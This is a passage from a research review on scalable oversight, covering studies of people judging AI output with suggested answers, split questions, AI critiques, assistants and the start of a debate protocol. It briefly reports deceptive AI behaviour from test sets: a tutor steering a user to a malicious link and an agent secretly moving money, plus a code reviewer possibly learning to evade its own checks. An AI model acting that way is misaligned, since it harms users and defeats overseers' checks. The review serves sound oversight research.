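For the first kind of help, 46 raters read GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers and its short explanation of each before giving their own. Their individual accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for raters without help.

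About two-thirds of this gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly by itself, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance. Raters did accept many wrong suggestions, but they were no less accurate on those questions than people without help, who also found them very hard. It also isn't clear that the help raised accuracy more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The two gains differ by about 12 points, and their published intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points on that difference.

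The help made raters' mistakes more alike. Majority voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% without the help, because different people made different mistakes, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% with it. A project that already collects three verdicts per question would therefore have gained about three points from the help, compared with about ten for a project that collects one.

Suggestions worked best when they were easy to check. On questions about a long story, raters with a proposed answer knew what to look for in the text. Suggestions did harm when checking was tedious, as with long chains of nested true-or-false statements, or when the answer was partly a matter of taste, as with the humour of cartoon captions. On some GPQA and BIG-Bench questions, raters settled on the first suggestion although the second was correct.

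### Splitting a question into parts

With the second kind of help, people have to answer only the parts of a question on which the AI has low confidence. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answered them all and gave its confidence in each answer. Raters had to answer any part where that confidence was below 80%, and could also correct the other parts. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers to all the parts into a final answer. The 59 raters in this group answered about one part in five.

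This produced fewer correct answers overall than giving no help, but the results varied widely between sets. Questions in FACTS Search often require a chain of facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. A rater can look up each fact separately, and the AI passed almost half of the parts to people. The majority got 11 of 20 questions right, compared with nine for people without help and six for the AI alone.

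On QuALITY, unaided raters answered six of 16 questions correctly, and the method raised that to ten. The AI also got ten when working alone, and it passed only 0.5% of the parts to the raters, so the improvement came mainly from the AI doing the work in their place.

The method failed on all 17 deception questions. GPT-5-mini broke the topic of the conversation into smaller questions, none of which were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. It turned one Hidden Agenda transcript, in which a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link, into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. For a SHADE-Arena transcript, in which the agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, it wrote 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself. On Web of Lies, it did check the false claim, but it asked raters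 about sources and other possible motives. Guessing would get about half of 17 yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests the final answers didn't address the original question.

GPQA failed for a different reason, with 11 of its 12 questions coming out wrong. These required someone to combine several pieces of expert knowledge, for example to work out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements and its symmetry. Lay raters couldn't supply the missing knowledge. On some questions, the AI gave every part a confidence of at least 90%, passed nothing to the rater to check, and still reached the wrong answer.

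Some BIG-Bench logic puzzles went wrong because the AI's list of parts left out the hardest step, solving the puzzle. The AI did translate each person's statement into logical notation.

Each set has between four and 46 questions, so most of the gains and losses are differences of only a few questions. The explanations for the failures are more convincing than the percentages because they come from reading what the AI had asked raters to do.

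### The follow-up with more questions

Shi and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, repeated the work with stronger models and many more questions. They collected verdicts from 416 raters on 3,957 questions in eight sets related to AI safety. The majority verdict of unaided raters was correct on 62.5% of questions, and the AI was correct on 65.3%. On 12.7% of questions, the raters were right and the AI was wrong.

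The researchers changed both kinds of help to address the earlier problems. They showed three possible answers in random order and left out the AI's confidence, so that raters would be less inclined to pick the first. When the AI split a question into parts, it had to explain how each part related to the original task.

Overall accuracy was 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with questions split into parts, close to the unaided 62.5%. But raters caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On questions that the AI had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with suggested answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with split questions. On questions that the AI had got right, it rose by 7 and 12 points, respectively. This is much stronger evidence of overreliance than the earlier study's because it covers over 1,000 questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 76. On one task set, raters also recognized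 fewer unsafe plans for household robots. Their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with split questions.

Hiding the AI's ranking did not solve the problem. On a task set about AI lies, when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Splitting questions into parts also left people little to do. On CulturalBench, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts.

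The groups worked in separate studies, and the records don't show that the researchers assigned raters to them at random, so part of the difference could come from differences between the raters. The AI models that helped raters couldn't search the web, while the versions used for comparison could do so on two of the task sets. This probably contributed to a 26-point drop on FACTS Search when raters saw suggested answers.

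Choosing between people and the AI by confidence did no better than before. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the test results, the system averaged 0.3 points below whichever was more accurate, the people or the AI.

### Fact-checking, where combining people and AI worked

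*Human-AI Complementarity*, the earlier fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, found a clearer benefit. Its raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The gold label for each sentence was the majority judgment of three specially trained fact-checkers.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini to check the same sentences. It broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority verdict.

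Sending people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less raised accuracy to 89.3%. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%. By the formula above, the gain is 280/1,918 × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The sentences on which the AI had low confidence were hard for it but less hard for people, which was not the case in most of the nine sets. Xu and colleagues found most of their small gain in FACTS Search, the most similar of the nine. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain may be slightly too high.

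They then tested which parts of the AI's work to show raters. Nine groups of roughly 72 people each received different kinds of help, and a tenth group received none. Eight groups saw a selection from one AI report, and the ninth saw two reports arguing for opposite verdicts. Figures marked "about" were converted from the paper's statistical model.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
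|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Verdict and confidence | About 68% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Four other selections from the reasoning, verdicts and confidence | About 69% to 71% |
| Two reports with opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

Only search results with quotations improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They raised it from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did no harm where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but lowered it to roughly 45%, judging from the overall score, where the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion, and could use a good quotation even when the AI had misread it.

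The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.023, and the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none of the nine had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would appear about 19% of the time. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, raters with quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

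In a further experiment, the researchers collected more verdicts from raters who saw the quotations. The majority verdict was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. However, many of these raters could have taken part before, whereas the 89.3% came from the first group of raters, and practice mattered a great deal.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, the combined system scored 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Unaided individuals got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right, up from 67.3%. Their accuracy fell to 70.0% when they were shown everything the AI had produced, including its verdict and confidence.

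## Help from AI-written critiques

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the only help that clearly raised accuracy was evidence that raters could check for themselves. A critique, which is a written list of problems in an output, also gives raters something to check. They can start by deciding whether a particular complaint is right instead of searching the whole output for a flaw that may not exist.

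Some criticisms are much easier to check than others. In the peer-review study by Kim and colleagues, a scientist praised one of GPT-5.2's criticisms because it "challenges the paper's internal consistency rather than requiring external knowledge or judgment". Anyone can confirm a criticism like that by comparing the two conflicting passages. Only a physicist would know that GPT-5.2's criticism of the CERN paper failed to account for usual practice in the field.

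### Early results on summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a language model at OpenAI to write and critique these summaries. One summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom when, according to the critique, it was a video game. A rater could confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

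Paid raters had unlimited time to list as many problems as they could find in summaries of passages between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens long. In half of the reviews, they also saw eight critiques written by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberately hidden flaw.

Raters given critiques listed about 50% more problems and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional problems were minor, and many were omissions. Because raters might have been accepting bad critiques, the people who had hidden flaws in the summaries checked the results. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The share of their complaints that were valid barely changed, from 73% without critiques to 71% with them. Valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which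 implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to critique code written by ChatGPT.

Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and wrote an explanation of each one. They tested each bug on an existing AI critic and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew which bugs the critiques should mention. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

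For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. In the team condition, they started from a critique by CriticGPT and could edit it, delete parts or add to it.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone, and teams caught about as many as the models. The paper shows these detection rates in a bar chart without printing the values. On planted bugs, other contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On errors ChatGPT made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the teams' critiques to human ones 60% of the time.

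The models' smaller lead on natural errors has at least two possible explanations. A person had already spotted every error in that set, so these errors were probably easier for people to find. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs, and one version learned not to report kinds of error that contractors seldom planted.

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some also lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

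The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT's critique identified a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% received a similarly poor rating.

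The two percentages cover different sets of answers, since the 24% includes only those in which CriticGPT had identified a problem. Some of the difference therefore comes from CriticGPT selecting which answers people should look at again. That selection is useful, but it means the critiques did not necessarily make people four times as good at finding errors. The comparison also didn't use gold labels, so some reviewers could have lowered a rating because of a problem that CriticGPT invented.

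### More real bugs, more invented ones

A critique with more complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticized. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which included more real problems but also more invented problems and trivial complaints.

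Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments. These teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, though more than people working alone. At the same level of thoroughness, the teams also made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

Critiques can still mislead raters by describing problems that don't exist. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters sometimes gave a wrong verdict after reading such a critique. In the STORYSUMM experiment, GPT-4's list of possible errors led freelancers to reject many faithful summaries.

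False complaints take time to check even when people reject them. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* compared an older version of ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that the humans raised. It also raised many others, of which about 40% were meaningful, and a programmer would have to check the rest to rule them out.

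In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI weighed these costs for a later code reviewer. They wanted comments with the highest value of

*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm),

where *p* is the probability that the comment is right. Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If fixing the bug now saves an hour, the comment is worth showing when *p* is above 31%. If it saves only ten minutes, *p* has to be above 83%.

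OpenAI therefore accepted a reviewer that missed slightly more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Programmers at the company changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that they found the comments useful, but a programmer can also change code because of a mistaken comment.

### Critiques and right-or-wrong verdicts

CriticGPT's main results measure how many bugs reviewers found and how thorough their critiques were, rather than how accurately people judged whether a program worked. McAleese and colleagues tested that accuracy in a smaller experiment, described in an appendix, and found no significant benefit.

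In that experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run the code. Guessing would score 50%. Contractors did much worse on harder problems, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help.

The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. They had to generate many solutions to find a working one for each hard problem, but they generated only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs. A better critic might have helped, but the result still suggests that people who find more planted bugs won't necessarily give more accurate verdicts on hard problems.

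The code in the main experiments was also short. Answers in the training data averaged under 400 tokens, and the critic did not have to search through several files. Trębacz and colleagues found that a later model caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the whole project and run code.

### Later tests with human raters

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested whether people can judge a critique of a critique more easily than the original answer. On mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams, a small model answered 46.1% correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached the right answer 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued the AI's critiques did so 56.3% of the time.

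The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 128 answers at each stage. If so, the seven-point lead over the model's answers represents a difference of nine answers. On an English exam with a larger model, people took 22 minutes to answer questions themselves but 15 minutes to judge the critiques of critiques. They also became more confident, though this is a good sign only if their accuracy rose too.

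The best recent evidence that written objections improve accuracy comes from the DeepFact study, in which specialists changed many of their wrong verdicts on research claims after reading an AI checker's reasons. The specialists also saw the checker's verdict, so the study doesn't show how much the reasons alone helped. In contrast, in an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review did not find a greater number of serious problems.

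Reading the same critique may also make raters' verdicts more alike, as suggested answers did in Xu and colleagues' study. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. But four ratings of one paper can't establish an effect.

### How often AI critics name the real error

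A critic can correctly reject a solution but give the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* tested for this with worked solutions in which experts had identified the errors. Models judged whether each solution was correct and explained any errors they found. A Claude model then compared these explanations with the experts'.

| Solutions | Reviewer | Flawed solutions rejected | Real error named | Correct solutions rejected |
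|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |
| | GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| | o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Medical exam questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 5% | 0% |
| | GPT-4o | 48% | 30% | 2% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 54% | 5% |
| | o3-mini | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| | One clinician | 44% | 34% | 8% |

OpenAI's o3-mini rejected nearly all of the flawed science solutions but named the real error in only 62% of them. In the other cases, a person who checked the model's complaint might find it baseless and approve the flawed solution. The scoring is strict, however, because the model had to find the first error the expert had marked. Even when o3-mini had both the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, it agreed with the expert on where the first error was only 74% of the time.

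The clinician's balanced accuracy was 68%, a chance-corrected score of 0.36. The researchers had chosen mostly questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, and doctors reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, with internet access. Some of their apparent mistakes may come from differences between British practice and the American exam.

People did much better when they had to support their verdicts with tests. Annotators judging short competition programs had to provide an input that broke the program if they called it faulty, or four inputs that it handled correctly if they approved it. Their accuracy was 98.4%, slightly above o3-mini's 97.2%. A critic that supplies a failing input gives a reviewer the same kind of evidence, since the reviewer can run the program on that input without trusting the critic's explanation.

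The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* adds o3 and Claude Opus 4, which did slightly better than o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet respectively. All these models are well behind the best available now, so their scores probably understate what a current critic can do. The test didn't measure whether people could use the models' explanations to reach the right verdict.

### When the critic is wrong or has the same blind spots

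The hardest task in *FindTheFlaws* used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Human experts identified what was wrong in only 26% of these arguments, and o3-mini did so in 24%. Agreement between experts was low, so some of the arguments may have had several faults. People seem to examine an argument less closely, or less successfully, when its conclusion is correct.

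Raters' attitudes to AI may also affect their accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who viewed AI more favourably left more of its wrong labels uncorrected. Offering extra pay to the top performers did not improve accuracy.

A critic's omissions do more harm when raters stop searching for flaws themselves. Suppose a rater finds 30% of flaws alone, a critic points out 70%, and the rater accepts 90% of its valid criticisms. If the rater still searches as carefully as before, and the two miss flaws independently, together they find 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or about 74%. If the rater only checks the critic's criticisms, they find 63%. If the critic points out just 20% of the flaws, the rater who keeps searching still finds about 43%, but the one who has stopped finds 18%, less than the 30% found without help. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT seldom added comments of their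 own, but this doesn't show whether they had stopped looking.

A critic is likely to miss many flaws in the output of the model it is based on, but a different model may do little better. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested this on GPT-4o's answers to questions about medical images. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and each critic chose that same share of answers for human correction. GPT-4o found 160 of its own errors, compared with 149 to 170 for five other models and 85 for random selection. The published figures imply about 283 errors in total, so even the best critic missed about 40% of them.

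A model's critiques may also leave out flaws that the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that models could sometimes recognize a poor answer without being able to explain the problem, and they saw no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models.

OpenAI's later reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes code in Codex, the company's programming tool. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers acted on 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written changes. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. It may share Codex's blind spots, or the bugs may have been harder to find. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but say they have no direct way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

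Different models can have the same weakness. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. They missed many flaws, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favoured specific, conventional and clearly described methods, even when those features contained the flaw.

Combining critics helps when they miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up across systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. To find an omission in a research paper, a critic has to know what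 the paper should have contained, whereas it can find one in a summary by comparing the summary with its source.

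## Help from an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong

Most people who consult an AI ask a question, read the answer or talk it over, and then make up their own minds, which is simpler than using a critic that looks only for problems. They know that the assistant is sometimes wrong, but not when. The natural test of this help is whether a person and an assistant together score higher than the deference baseline, which is the score for accepting every answer the assistant gives.

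### Exam questions and timed reading

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran an early and influential test with a chatbot built on a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model. Five people answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another five answered QuALITY questions, with five minutes for each. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot, then a different 100 without help or outside sources.

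In each group of five, one person did far better alone than the other four (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded both people because the experiment was meant for people who know less than the model, so the human results come from the remaining eight.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, vote weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
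| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals with the chatbot beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks. The margin of error on their scores is between four and eight points, depending on how often the four people made the same mistakes, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. Even without help, these people scored well above chance, with chance-corrected scores of 0.43 on MMLU and 0.31 on QuALITY.

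Participants on MMLU learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them. Others asked about each option separately and reset the conversation in between, to see whether the replies were consistent. On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and looked for them in the story.

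The chatbot also made people more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% and came to exceed their accuracy. When the weighted vote was at its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

### Knowledge that the model lacked

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones were associated with worse answers on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered by themselves when they could and otherwise deferred to the chatbot, which would produce this pattern.

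Hard questions would lead to longer conversations under any strategy, so the message counts don't settle the matter. But the accuracy figures fit the explanation well. Correcting 57.2% for guessing suggests that participants knew about 43% of the answers. If they had accepted the model's direct answer on the rest, and the model was equally accurate on both kinds of question, they would have scored

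0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

almost exactly the 75.4% they achieved. The true figure for this strategy is probably somewhat lower, because questions that people can answer tend to be easier for models too.

The same reasoning shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as models improve. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right a share *m* of the time, the gain over the model alone is

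*k* + (1 − *k*) × *m* − *m* = *k* × (1 − *m*).

For someone who knows 43% of the answers, this gain is about 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time, four points at 90%, and less than half a point at 99%. The real gain would shrink even faster if the model's remaining errors were on questions that few people can answer.

Prior knowledge can't explain the QuALITY result, since the participants had not read the stories before. The number of messages they exchanged with the chatbot also had no relationship with accuracy. The same calculation, with "knowing" redefined as what someone learned in five minutes' reading, gives 72%, compared with the actual 76.8%. Participants could check the chatbot against the text, and one found that even a paraphrase usually contained a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that led to the right passage. This kind of help can remain useful as the model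 improves, provided the rater has something to check.

### Better than a person, worse than the AI

Recchia and colleagues used questions on law, medicine and Lojban that few lay people could answer, to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 without consulting anything else, and then answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. The instructions recommended the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues. When asked directly beforehand, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

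Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the deference baseline was 75%. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person would get 55 of 100 two-option questions right alone, and an AI gets 75 right. The person rejects 20 of the AI's answers, of which 8 are wrong and 12 are right. The final score is

75 + 8 − 12 = 71.

The assistant's help raised accuracy by 16 points, but accepting every answer it gave would have raised it by 20. With two options, rejecting answers improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected ones are wrong. When three-quarters of all the answers are right, a rater needs to choose quite well which ones to reject just to match the accuracy of accepting them all.

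In the experiment, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they also missed roughly 100 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, despite its earlier mistake. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. The rest included slips and cases where the participant learned nothing useful. Looking for contradictions would be much less effective against a model that was wrong but consistent.

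Half of the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But on questions the model got wrong, those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate (p < 0.001), and their accuracy did not fall by a similar amount on questions it got right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong, so the result needs repeating. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because they became less sure of a model that was usually right.

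### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

People in the main experiment had much more time and could use the web. For each of the 48 questions, the 106 freelancers estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave final estimates. Researchers call this open consultancy, because the AI argues for whichever answer it would normally give.

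Half of the freelancers also received six research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, it suggested looking up "klaku" and "krixa", the only words that differed. People with this guidance averaged 73% and people without it 74%, both just under the 75% baseline. Among the first 67 participants, the guidance seemed to lower accuracy slightly (72% against 74%). Among the remaining 39, who earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers, it made no significant difference. Specialists reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had got wrong, and thought that on average only 39% were likely to help a lay person find the right answer.

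Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Their written explanations suggest this was because many treated a failure to find anything against the answer as support for it. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

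A fruitless search is some evidence that an answer is right, but usually not much. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never count against a right one. Finding nothing should then raise a person's confidence from 75% to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%.

Someone who weighed the evidence this way would still become less confident in wrong answers on average, because some searches would show that the answers were wrong. The participants instead became more confident in wrong answers on average, which is good evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The 12 wrong answers may also have been unusually convincing, or unusually hard to check online.

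Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if seeing the AI's answer pulls everyone's accuracy towards the AI's, which helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones.

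Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested two simple procedures on lay people, using two-option questions and models from 2023. Raters who know the subject can outperform the AI that helps them, as specialists did in the DeepFact study.

### Explanations, sources and interfaces

Other researchers have tried to reduce overreliance by changing what people see beside an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, 162 members of the public judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, so the deference baseline was about 70%. The researchers randomly assigned each person one kind of supporting information. The false approval rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance figures.

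| What people could consult | Accuracy | Answers accepted | False approval rate | Time per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three relevant passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 19% | 33 seconds |
| An AI's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 60% | 25 seconds |

Overall accuracy differed only slightly between the groups, and the differences were not statistically significant, but the groups treated wrong answers very differently. People who read explanations accepted nearly all of the correct answers and more than half of the wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy was about 69%, compared with 82% for the other two groups. Participants rated the explanations as no more trustworthy than the passages or the article, but they put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

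This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that the AI would say whether the answer was correct. An explanation that weighs both the case for the answer and the case against it might do less damage. Xu and colleagues' raters, who saw explanations of two likely answers, did no worse where the AI was wrong.

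Links to sources can make people more sceptical of wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight two-option factual questions, each with a response from an AI. Half of the responses were wrong. People could open the source links but were asked not to search the web.

| What the response contained | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average |
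|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Accuracy on the assistant's wrong answers clearly improved only when people were shown sources without an explanation, and even then they were near chance overall. This is partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Participants also opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

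Kim and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One response, for example, claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would put Brazil's share at about half.

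Warnings seem to make people more cautious about an AI's advice without making them better at judging it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages and implying the answer instead of stating it. These changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't help people tell when the advice was worth following.

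A clearer layout may help people find the faulty step in an argument. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested this on 125 undergraduates, who checked worked solutions to school mathematics problems with no time limit. Students who read ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly. Those who could step through the solution scored between 80.6% and 85.6%, and a diagram linking each step to the next gave the best result. However, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The students also had to say which step was wrong, which they couldn't do just by rejecting every solution. On this task, the diagram raised accuracy from 66.1% to 85.2%.

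An earlier attempt to teach people where a model tends to fail did not make them more accurate when they worked with an AI. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) instead measured how well people could predict whether the model would succeed on a given question, and found that teaching improved their predictions. Better predictions may not make people more accurate, because a person can rightly distrust an answer and still be unable to work out the correct one.

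## Help from debate between two AI systems

A person talking to a single assistant has to find its mistakes alone. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to both train and check AI systems. They reasoned that a system rewarded for winning debates would learn to avoid claims that an equally capable opponent could refute.

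The proposal rests on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For a refutation to work, the opponent has to notice the lie, find evidence against it and explain that evidence briefly. The judge then has to follow the explanation, be able to check the evidence, and give it more weight than fluent or confident wording. For example, if opponents soundly refute 90% of lies and the judge recognizes 60% of those refutations, debate exposes only 54% of the lies. Even if better debaters refuted every lie, debate would expose only 60% of them unless the judge also recognized more of the refutations.

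### How a debate and a consultancy work

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both with two-option questions from the QuALITY reading dataset. The debaters had the whole story, but the judge never saw it.

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and states how likely each one is.
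2. Each debater writes an opening statement of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of these can be quotations, which the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, gives new probabilities, and either ends the debate or asks for another round.
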